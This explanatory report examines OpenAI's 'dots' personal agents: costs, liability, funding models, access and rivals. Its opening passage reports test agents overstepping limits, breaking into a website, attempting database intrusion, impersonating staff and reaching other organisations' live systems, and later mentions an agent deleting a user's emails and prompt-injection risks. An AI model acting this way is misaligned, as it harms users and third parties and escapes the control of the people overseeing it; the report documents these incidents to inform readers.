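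The break-in is poor evidence of how often a dot would attack a website. It happened in a cybersecurity test, where the agents were told to hack and scored on it, whereas a dot should refuse to hack. The test also ran over a thousand agents at once, while a dot mostly does errands for one person. OpenAI also says it has significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

It is better evidence that agents can treat a restriction as an obstacle to their goal. Other tests have produced similar behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. *Where the check lives* reports that the agents called a planted decoy service 36,411 times in three hours, and that they also attempted to break into a database and impersonated staff. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs, it found three incidents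 in which its Claude models reached other organisations' live systems, about one run in 47,000.

A dot also has some advantages that the test agents lacked. It starts with legitimate access to the user's email and accounts, so it can overstep without breaking into anything. GPT-6 Astra is also very good at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An ordinary user's approval settings are a weaker barrier than those systems' defenses, so a lot depends on the model not trying to bypass the settings.

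### Who pays for a loss

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A ruling against OpenAI could influence how much care courts expect from companies that run agents, but it wouldn't by itself compensate a user whose dot booked the wrong hotel.

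That user would probably bear the loss in most cases. Nearly all American states have adopted a model law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid even if no person reviewed it, so a shop can usually treat a dot's order as the user's own. A Canadian tribunal applied similar logic in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people because it had put the chatbot to work, as a user does with a dot.

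OpenAI says the wallet leaves existing card protections in place for eligible disputes, and American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a purchase that the user confirmed with a fingerprint will rarely count as unauthorised, even if a malicious web page led the dot to suggest it. The wallet's record helps a user dispute a charge they never approved, but it also helps the bank if the user approved a charge too quickly.

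| What goes wrong | Where an American user could turn first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the card without approval | The card issuer | Showing that the user didn't approve it |
| The shop never delivers | The card issuer | Deadlines and proof |
| The dot picks the wrong item and the user approves it | The shop's returns policy | The order was valid |
| The dot deletes files or misses a deadline | OpenAI | Its terms of use |

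The terms of use are a serious obstacle to compensation. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American users limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. For someone on the $20-a-month plan, that is at most $240. A court may refuse to apply such a limit in some circumstances, but few people would go to court over a lost hotel deposit.

European consumers will soon have somewhat stronger protection. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data without proof of negligence, and they can't exclude that liability in their terms. The user still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive doesn't cover purely financial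 losses. A dot that wipes a family's photographs could fall under it, but one that books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day probably wouldn't.

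## What the assistant costs to run and who pays

OpenAI pays for every step a dot takes, including the steps that end in a mistake. Sam Altman told Ortiz that dots were at first only for Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, partly because dots need so much computing power. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in early November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called them "on the compute heavy side". OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a dot's daily cost, though its promise of an assistant for everyone on Earth probably depends on that number more than on any other.

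### Why an always-on agent costs more than a chat

Most of the extra cost comes from tokens. Each step of an errand uses more tokens than the last because the record of earlier steps keeps growing. If an errand starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and memories, and each step adds 2,000 more, such as the text of a web page, the agent processes almost 3 million tokens over 50 steps. That is about 300 times as many as a chatbot processes when it answers once from the same starting material.

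Providers reduce this cost by caching, or saving the model's calculations on text it has already processed. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the 50 steps cost the same as about 390,000 new tokens, or 39 chat answers. But caches usually expire within minutes or hours, so a dot that starts up the next day to check whether a shop has replied may have to reprocess the whole record at full price.

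An assistant that checks for changes in the background costs money to run even when nothing has changed. Checking an account every 15 minutes, at 5,000 tokens per check, would process 480,000 tokens a day, and most checks would find nothing. Ordinary software can do many of these checks for almost nothing. For example, it can compare today's price with yesterday's and start the model only if the price has changed. It is harder to save money on help the user hasn't asked for, because a simple program can't tell which of 60 new emails the user would want to hear about.

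Each dot's cloud computer adds to the cost. If a machine that can run a browser costs one cent an hour, it costs 24 cents a day running constantly and 2 cents running for two hours. OpenAI presumably suspends idle machines, since otherwise the computer could cost more than the model for a user with few errands.

OpenAI's competitors have the same problem. In early November, a user of Grok Bot, the agent SpaceX launched in August, ran out of usage four days early and asked Elon Musk for more. Musk replied that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, explains that people who use an agent more drive up its costs without necessarily paying more. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and Musk said they were using it more each week. Mark Zuckerberg has also told analysts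 that Meta's assistant, Muse, is costly to run, and Meta expects to make it ten times more efficient within a year. Musk had a reason to stress the cost because he was defending an unpopular limit, but three companies with different models are unlikely to have the same complaint by chance.

At a flat monthly price, a few heavy users can make a plan lose money even when most subscribers are profitable. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, or about 66 cents a day. If nine in ten subscribers cost OpenAI 20 cents a day and the tenth costs $6, the average cost is 78 cents a day and the plan loses money.

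Companies therefore limit usage and sell larger allowances to people who want more. OpenAI has Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and for the first month after launch it didn't count dots towards any plan's allowance. Limits protect the company's finances, but they prevent an agent from being always on if it uses up its allowance before the end of the month.

### How OpenAI cut the cost

At launch, all dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest model at the time. On 3 November OpenAI announced that it would begin model routing, sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. OpenAI sent some of the work to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that needs less computing power.

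The saving depends on how often the small model succeeds. Suppose Terra costs a fifth as much as Astra per task and can take 70% of the tasks. The average cost then falls to 44% of its earlier level. If Terra fails at one in ten of its tasks and Astra has to redo them, the cost falls only to 51%. (These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

This assumes that somebody notices the failures. If Terra misreads a shop's price-match policy and the dot reports that no refund is possible, the user loses $300 while OpenAI saves money. The router also has to estimate a task's difficulty before the work starts, and many errands look easy until the agent reads the conditions. A company with high costs will be tempted to send too many tasks to the small model, and users would have trouble noticing.

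OpenAI has also reduced the number of tokens per task. Later steps in a task process more tokens because the record keeps growing, so if a better model finishes the errand above in 25 steps instead of 50, it processes about 70% fewer tokens.

The largest reported saving came with GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. OpenAI says it costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in LifeVal (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A month earlier, Fry had said that bringing dots to most people would take a breakthrough in efficiency, and OpenAI now says it has made one. On 2 December it added dots to the Plus plan without raising the price. Plus costs a fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan, so a sevenfold saving is roughly enough to make that possible, at least if Plus subscribers use their dots as much as Pro subscribers do.

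Without a LifeVal score for Sol, it is unclear how much of the saving comes from lower quality. The comparison is also only with Astra, and some tasks had already moved to Terra by then, so the average cost of a dot probably fell by less than a factor of seven in November. Cheaper tokens also may not make the assistant cheaper, because people may give it more work and OpenAI plans to have dots do more in the background.

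### Ten cents a day

A convenient assumption for estimating the cost of giving everyone an assistant is 10 cents per user per day. At an assumed $1 per million new tokens, the 50-step errand described earlier costs 39 cents. After 2 cents a day for the cloud computer, the remaining 8 cents would pay for one such errand about every five days. If tokens cost a seventh as much, it would pay for about ten errands a week. So 10 cents a day might buy a basic but useful assistant.

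| Cost per user per day | Per user per year | One billion users | Eight billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $3.65 | $3.65 billion | $29.2 billion |
| 10 cents | $36.50 | $36.5 billion | $292 billion |
| 66 cents (the whole price of Plus) | $240 | $240 billion | $1.9 trillion |

At 10 cents per user per day, one billion users would cost slightly more than the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI expects in 2026. If none of them paid, the company's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income, would rise from $45 billion this year to more than $80 billion. That estimate is somewhat too high because OpenAI already pays for its free users' chats, and a dot would replace some of those chats. Eight billion users would cost more than eight times the company's expected 2026 revenue.

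One Plus subscription would cover the cost of the subscriber's own assistant and more than five others. To fund assistants for everyone on Earth this way, about 1.2 billion people, or 15% of the world's population, would have to subscribe. OpenAI would also have to spend all the subscription revenue on running the assistants, leaving none for staff, training new models or the rest of ChatGPT.

At 1 cent per person a day, serving the whole world would cost $29 billion a year, which a company with OpenAI's ambitions could conceivably afford. A further tenfold reduction is plausible after the savings of the past few months. But OpenAI could also use those savings to make the assistant do ten times as much, and its idea of a personal AGI gives it a good reason to. The best assistant OpenAI can build may therefore not get cheaper to run, even though the cost of a fixed amount of help will almost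 certainly fall.

### OpenAI's finances and computing capacity

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

The change is smaller over two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gave the earlier forecast as $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, a total of $82 billion. The new total is $85 billion, so OpenAI seems to be mostly spending money earlier, not spending more. However, the lower figure for 2027 comes with a forecast that revenue will triple to about $105 billion.

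That forecast looks optimistic. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Annualised revenue projects recent subscriptions and usage over a whole year. To reach $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average more than twice the November rate throughout the year.

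Computing power is one of the main reasons for the losses. OpenAI estimated earlier this year that its agreements to buy computing power would cost about $750 billion through 2030 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). That is more than 20 times its 2026 revenue, but running eight billion assistants at 10 cents a day each would cost as much in under three years. OpenAI also needs the capacity for training, research and business customers. It is developing its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which could lower the cost of each token and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

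Signed agreements don't guarantee that the capacity will arrive on time. Many Americans oppose new data centres near their homes, and Forlini notes that their opposition could slow permits or stop some projects. In November OpenAI began calling its data centres "compute campuses" and promised not to take limited electricity from local families.

Large agreements could help free users. If OpenAI has to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, running free assistants at quiet hours adds little to its costs, and much of a dot's background work can wait until night. This only works while there is spare capacity. SpaceX rents part of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Musk says customers are renewing those contracts at higher prices. When other companies will pay that much, using chips to serve free users has a high opportunity cost.

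OpenAI is also having trouble raising money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. According to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), the company had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time. It has also put off its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

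OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to last over two years at the forecast rate. But it would be hard to persuade reluctant investors to fund a free service that could nearly double the company's losses, so the money would probably have to come from somewhere else.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3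 billion after Cyber Monday. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

Even at that rate, advertising brings in only about $3 a year for each weekly user, or less than a cent a day. That revenue would have to grow about twelvefold to pay for an assistant that costs 10 cents a day. That is possible, since Meta earned roughly $48 in advertising for each of its daily users in 2024. But advertisers pay far more to reach Americans than to reach people in poor countries, who are also the least able to subscribe.

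OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that the ads don't influence those answers, and that advertisers can't see private chats (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*). These rules are sensible for a chatbot because users can ignore a labelled ad below an answer.

An agent makes the rules harder to apply. If a dot compares internet plans overnight and recommends one, the user may never look at a page where an ad could appear. The most valuable thing OpenAI could sell to an internet provider would then be the recommendation. Even without selling it, OpenAI could let advertising affect which offers a dot looks at first, or how often it interrupts the user with something to buy. Dots are currently available only on plans without ads, so this conflict will become serious if OpenAI brings them to free users.

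Personal data adds to the problem, because free users in the United States have been able to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT since October. Keeping chats from advertisers doesn't determine what information OpenAI itself may use to choose ads, and someone who has just run short of money is a valuable target for a lender.

Outsiders could test for some of this by giving many identical accounts the same shopping task and checking whether the recommendations change when a shop starts or stops advertising. A single user couldn't detect a small bias, because one slightly worse internet plan looks like an ordinary mistake.

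### A share of purchases

OpenAI could instead charge shops when an assistant buys from them. When it first let people buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged shops a small fee for each completed purchase. It has since added ChatGPT Wallet and shopping features such as virtual try-on for clothes, though it is unclear whether OpenAI takes a fee on what dots buy through the wallet. Meta takes a cut of transactions through Muse.

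With a 2% fee, each user would have to buy $1,825 of goods a year through the assistant to cover $36.50. Many Americans could easily spend that much, but it is more than many people in poor countries earn in a year.

A fee gives OpenAI a reason to favour shops that pay it, and also to favour buying over not buying. If OpenAI had earned 2% on the original purchase of the TV, a successful $300 refund could cost it $6. It could also miss out on a fee when a dot finds a way to repair a washing machine or tells its user that last year's coat is fine. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by charging every shop the same rate and keeping the fee out of the information given to the model, but it would still earn more when people spend more.

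### Money from business customers

OpenAI's revenue from businesses could pay for other people's assistants. To attract more business customers, OpenAI is letting enterprise teams use dots at no extra cost until 13 January. But a billion free assistants at 10 cents a day would cost more than a third of OpenAI's forecast revenue for next year, and OpenAI would also have to cover the cost of serving its business customers. It can't simply raise business prices to fund a free service, because it competes with Anthropic, which took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter, about $7 billion more than OpenAI.

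This revenue probably biases the assistant's advice the least, because a bank that buys software for its staff has no direct interest in which coat a user chooses. A conflict arises when the user has a dispute with a large OpenAI customer. A dot that challenges a bank fee or an insurer's refusal to pay is working against a company that may spend millions on OpenAI's products.

The more likely effect is on quality, because paying customers come first when capacity is short. In October, OpenAI gave paid plans GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and gave free and Go users the smaller GPT-6 Luna. That is reasonable for a company that has to pay its bills, but a free dot on a weaker model would misread more leases and miss more deadlines.

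### Public funding

Governments could pay for assistants as they pay for libraries. Altman and Pachocki compared their plan with the electrification of rural America, which depended heavily on federal loans. At 10 cents a day, an assistant would cost $36.50 per person a year. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to around $12 billion a year, which the federal government could afford. But in many low-income countries, $36.50 per person is more than the government spends on health care in a year.

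OpenAI has mostly approached governments as customers. For example, it has offered California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and a 50% discount on usage. This helps officials do their work, but it doesn't give residents an assistant that works for them.

A government that paid for an assistant would have little reason to make it push products. But people often need help against the government, such as when they appeal a refused benefit or a tax bill. The agency that pays could ask for rules on what the assistant says about the agency's decisions, or for access to what people tell it. The government could instead give users vouchers for an assistant of their choice, which would give officials less influence over any one provider. Vouchers would also let users leave an assistant whose advice they no longer trust, though the new one would have to learn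 about them from the beginning.

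## Who can use such an assistant so far

Dots come only with OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions and with accounts that employers pay for. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and some paying users have a plan that doesn't include dots. OpenAI has not yet used advertising, shop fees or public money to give dots to free users.

### How dots reached subscribers

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for people on ChatGPT Pro and companies on Business Premium. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports that the first release was mostly limited to selected markets outside the European Union. In November OpenAI tested dots with some Plus subscribers. On 18 November it switched them on by default for eligible large companies, universities and healthcare organisations, unless an administrator had opted out. On 2 December it opened them to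 Plus subscribers worldwide, customers on the cheaper Business Standard plan, and customers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

According to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), the worldwide rollout is gradual, and OpenAI has published neither a full list of supported countries nor a date by which every eligible subscriber will have a dot. Some functions are available in far fewer places. Only Americans can use ChatGPT Wallet, and only some Pro subscribers in the United States, Canada and Mexico can text their dot. A Plus subscriber in Kenya, for example, might have a dot that can find a cheap flight but can't pay for it through the wallet.

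Plus subscribers also have a daily limit on how much work a dot can do. Once they reach it, they can still talk to the dot, but it can't start new tasks in other conversations until the limit resets. OpenAI has raised the limit for now and says it may lower it later.

Dots reached Plus subscribers nine weeks after Pro subscribers. Forlini notes that OpenAI often gives new features to its highest-paying subscribers first, as it did with Codex in May 2025. Some of these features reach free users quickly. In 2025, a lighter version of Deep Research reached them less than three months after the Pro release. But dots probably cost much more to run, and Samir Ahmed of OpenAI's technical staff told The Verge that there is no timetable for bringing them to free users.

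At the launch event, Altman told reporters to expect "a mass-market [product] for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. This is the closest OpenAI has come to giving a schedule for its promise to everyone on Earth, but it doesn't commit the company to a year, and the mass-market product may not be a dot.

### What free users get instead

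Free users have had unlimited text chats since August, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). They can also have up to three scheduled tasks at a time, each running once or repeating at most once a day. Plus and Pro subscribers can have a task start when something happens in another app, such as an email arriving, but free and Go users can't.

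Three daily tasks are enough for a morning news summary, a reminder to practise Spanish and a check on the price of a flight. They are less useful for anything urgent. Someone looking for an apartment may hear about a new listing almost a day after it appears, when the landlord has already chosen a tenant.

Free users also have to come up with the tasks themselves. Altman argued for proactive AI on the grounds that most people don't know how to use AI well. Those people are probably less likely than enthusiasts to pay for ChatGPT, so OpenAI currently sells unprompted help mainly to people who need it less.

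### Users and paying subscribers

OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* against comparing the subscriber total directly with the 50 million OpenAI reported in February, because the new total includes business customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put paying business users at more than 9 million in February. If OpenAI counts them the same way now, the combined total has grown from about 59 million to more than 100 million, or by roughly 70%, rather than doubling.

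The number of people who could have a dot is smaller than 100 million because it excludes subscribers to Go, the cheap plan with ads. Go began in India and expanded to 170 countries (Lacsina, *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut*). OpenAI expected it to become very popular. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, describes the company's forecast as a "massive shift" in a business that had earned most of its revenue from $20 subscriptions. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its subscribers are on Go, but the share could easily be large. The new total suggests that consumer subscriptions are short of the forecast, with less than a month of the year left.

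ChatGPT's total audience, free and paying, may be growing more slowly too. It had 900 million weekly users in late February. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the figure at 1.2 billion by 29 September, and OpenAI gave about the same number in December, though rounding could hide some growth. Even at the earlier rate of about 43 million new users a month, ChatGPT would need more than 13 years to reach everyone.

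India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and their number has doubled since January. But Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, described turning them into subscribers as a challenge in an interview relayed by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). A Plus subscription costs almost a tenth of India's GDP per person. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of Go, so the number of Indian subscribers may be a poor measure of how many people there will pay.

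### Barriers other than price

If OpenAI made dots free tomorrow under its present rules, fewer than half of the people on Earth could use one:

| Group | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 100% |
| People online | 6.0 billion | 73% |
| People online where OpenAI offers ChatGPT | about 4.6 billion | 56% |
| Adults among them | about 3.7 billion | 45% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 15% |
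| Paying subscribers | just over 100 million | 1.2% |

The first two rows are 2025 figures. The third is a rough estimate from national counts of internet users, and the fourth is based on the assumption that a fifth of the people in the third are under 18.

**People offline.** The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025. Nearly all of them live in low- and middle-income countries. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, estimates that about 300 million people have no mobile coverage, so most people who are offline live within range of a network. Those within range mostly lack a suitable phone, money for data, or the skills and confidence to go online, and OpenAI can't fix much of this by making its models cheaper.

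An assistant also needs data and online services to work with. Someone who has just bought a first smartphone may have no email archive, online bank account or landlord with a website. For them, a dot would be closer to a chatbot, even if it used the same model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists most of the world's countries, including Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan. It omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. About 1.75 billion people, more than a fifth of humanity, live in the omitted places, four in five of them in mainland China. Some use ChatGPT anyway by disguising their location, but OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend their accounts.

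OpenAI can't remove this barrier alone. American sanctions restrict business with several of these countries, and China blocks ChatGPT and requires public AI services to register with the authorities. Many people in China do have other assistants, such as Alibaba's Qwen app, which began ordering food and booking travel for users in January 2026. Everyone could conceivably get a personal assistant, even if some people get theirs from other companies.

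The restriction also affects travellers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while in an unsupported country, and sometimes after they return home. Losing access to a chatbot is an inconvenience, but a user locked out of a dot may be unable to approve a payment due that week.

**Languages.** Models usually do worse in languages with little written material online. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025 on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, it scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. But exam questions don't measure whether an assistant can negotiate with a landlord in Yoruba, and the test left out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

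The same text also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In OpenAI's 2024 example, a sentence took 24 tokens in English and 33 in Gujarati, even after the company had greatly reduced the number of tokens Gujarati needs. If the difference were similar across a whole task, a Gujarati speaker's assistant would cost about 38% more to run, or reach its limit sooner.

People can call their dot and speak to it, which could help the roughly 740 million adults who can't read. They still have to check a total or an address before approving a purchase. The dot could read it aloud, but then they depend on the dot to read it accurately.

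Dots are only for people aged 18 and over. About 2.4 billion people, nearly three in ten, are younger than that. The limit seems sensible for software that spends money and signs in to accounts, but it means OpenAI doesn't intend the current product for everyone. It excludes, for instance, teenagers who would benefit from a dot because they manage paperwork for parents who don't speak the local language.

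The limit can also affect adults. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, and an adult it misjudges has to send a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company, to regain full access (Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026)). OpenAI introduced this check to limit sensitive content, before dots existed. If OpenAI uses the same estimate for dots, some adults will have to send a selfie to another company to use the assistant.

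**Disability.** The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, about one in six, have a significant disability. Some of them could gain more from an assistant than anyone else. Many websites have buttons and form fields that a blind person's screen reader can't identify. WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, tested a million home pages in 2025 and found detectable faults on about 95% of them. A dot could fill in such a form, and a person who can't use a keyboard could ask it to do so by voice.

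Disabled people may find it harder to supervise a dot than to use one. If the live view of its cloud browser is only video, a screen reader can't describe it, so a blind user would have to rely on the dot's description of the page. People with dementia or an intellectual disability may need a relative to review the dot's approval requests, but OpenAI designed a personal dot for one account holder. The company doesn't seem to have published tests of dots with disabled users, though such tests would be a fairly cheap way to find these problems.

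### Rival assistants

Meta set a similar goal ten months before OpenAI's June plan. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company wanted to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone". Superintelligence normally means AI far beyond human ability, so taken literally this is a larger promise than a personal AGI. Zuckerberg suggested that people would use it to pursue their own goals, partly through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with using such AI centrally to automate all valuable work.

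Meta launched its assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026. It is free, and Zuckerberg plans to pay for it with a cut of the transactions it makes. People who can't afford a subscription therefore have a better chance of getting an agent from Meta than from OpenAI. Meta can also advertise Muse on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which about 3.5 billion people used each day in late 2025. But as of early December, Muse was not yet open to consumers in Europe. Meta also may not hurry to serve the poorest countries, because it would earn little from people who make few purchases.

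Meta also controls an important channel, WhatsApp. In January 2026 it barred competitors' general-purpose chatbots from the app, where OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT. Competition authorities in several places objected, and the ban may no longer apply everywhere. But in countries where many people do most things online through WhatsApp, Meta's rules could still determine which assistants they can easily reach.

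Other companies have mostly started with paying customers or small tests. SpaceX's Grok Bot has hundreds of thousands of paying users. Anthropic released Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview, an early version for testing, and has not yet brought it to European consumers. The startup Instinct makes an agent for personal errands that people use by messaging it. A small company has no advertising business or office software to protect, which may be good for its users, but they could lose their assistant if the company runs out of money.

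Google, Apple and Microsoft already have much of the information an assistant needs, because people use these companies' email, calendars and devices. Google introduced Gemini Agent in November 2025 for American subscribers to its most expensive plan. Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini models for a more personal version of Siri. Siri has no subscription fee, but Apple's AI features need a fairly new device, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later. In February 2026, Microsoft began a small preview of Copilot Tasks, which works on errands in the background.

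People can also run an agent themselves. The best-known open-source one is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in late 2025. Its code is free. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps.

| Assistant | Who can get it | Who pays | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Adults on Plus, Pro and business plans | Subscribers and employers | OpenAI, and employers on work accounts |
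| Muse | Consumers, but not yet in Europe | Businesses, through a cut of transactions | Meta |
| Grok Bot | Mostly subscribers | Subscribers, with SpaceX covering any shortfall | SpaceX |
| Claude Duet | Users of the research preview | Probably Claude subscribers | Anthropic |
| Instinct | Consumers who message it | Probably users and investors | The startup |
| Gemini Agent | At launch, Americans on the top plan | Subscribers | Google |
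| Siri | Owners of recent Apple devices | Buyers of the devices | Apple |
| Copilot Tasks | At first, a small test group | Microsoft, during the preview | Microsoft |
| OpenClaw | Anyone able to install and maintain it | The user, for the computer and the model | The user, partly |

The Google and Microsoft rows describe how those products started, and both companies have probably widened access since.

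For every assistant except OpenClaw, the company behind it can change the price, limits or rules, and users must accept the change or leave. Users can set permissions, as they can with a dot, but only those the company offers. Other businesses also have some control. For example, Amazon makes Muse less useful by refusing to let it shop on Amazon's site.

OpenClaw gives its users more control, but most of them still depend on a company for the model. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription. They could still use Claude by paying for each token, which can cost far more for an agent that works all day. Users can avoid this dependence by downloading an open model and running it at home, but the models that fit on a home computer are much weaker. Before special training, Qwen3.5-27B, which can run on a good graphics card, passed less than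 a third as many tasks on *Claw-Anything* as GPT-5.5.

Running an agent at home also makes the user responsible for its security. OpenClaw deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI for a living. Most people who can't afford a dot would find it difficult to install OpenClaw, let alone protect it from prompt injection. Where Meta offers Muse, it is the more realistic alternative for them.

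## What regular use does to people

In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki write that AI should work for people by "helping them pursue their own goals, increasing their capabilities". The best test of whether dots do this would be to give them to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' progress toward their goals some months later. Dots are barely two months old, and nobody seems to have published such a trial. Nearly all the good studies are about chatbots or tutoring programs, and some of their results may not carry over to an agent that works in the background.

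### Time and output

The best evidence comes from office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 companies for six months. A random selection of them got an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks. The workers seem to have kept the time for themselves, which is a good result by the standard of the June plan, though their employers may disagree. A dot could save more time because it can also send replies and chase answers, but it could save less if the user has to check everything it writes.

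People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in their own software projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models have improved a lot since then, and in February 2026 METR thought newer tools probably did speed programmers up. It had trouble measuring by how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Although the slowdown is out of date, people may still misjudge the time AI saves them, which is another reason for caution about Newton's estimate of the time his dot saved.

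OpenAI's own evidence is about how much people use agents. *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) covers Codex, which many people now use for more than coding. By May, 70.2% of sampled individual users had made at least one request for a job that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one for a job of more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times. The figures count requests whether or not they succeeded, so the 25.6% includes someone who asked once for a ten-hour job and got nothing usable.

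OpenAI also reports that median token use among its legal staff was 13 times as high in June as in the previous November, and 56 times as high among its researchers. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the heaviest-using tenth of companies generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical companies. These figures don't show how much more people got done, and token use would fall if a better model did the same jobs in fewer steps.

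According to the June report, engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex. Many of them would once have had to ask an engineer to do this work, so the finding fits the plan's phrase about increasing people's capabilities. But they work at an AI company, with experts nearby to help when something breaks.

Saving the user time can also leave other people worse off. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial in which teachers used AI and their students felt less motivated to learn and found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. A dot that writes to its user's friends could have a similar effect on them, and a study that surveyed only users would miss it. There seem to be no good trials of assistants at home, although many of OpenAI's recent examples are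 household errands.

### Learning

The 2026 trials of AI tutors seem to contradict one another. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (SD), according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). The SD measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. It is also more than a year of typical progress.

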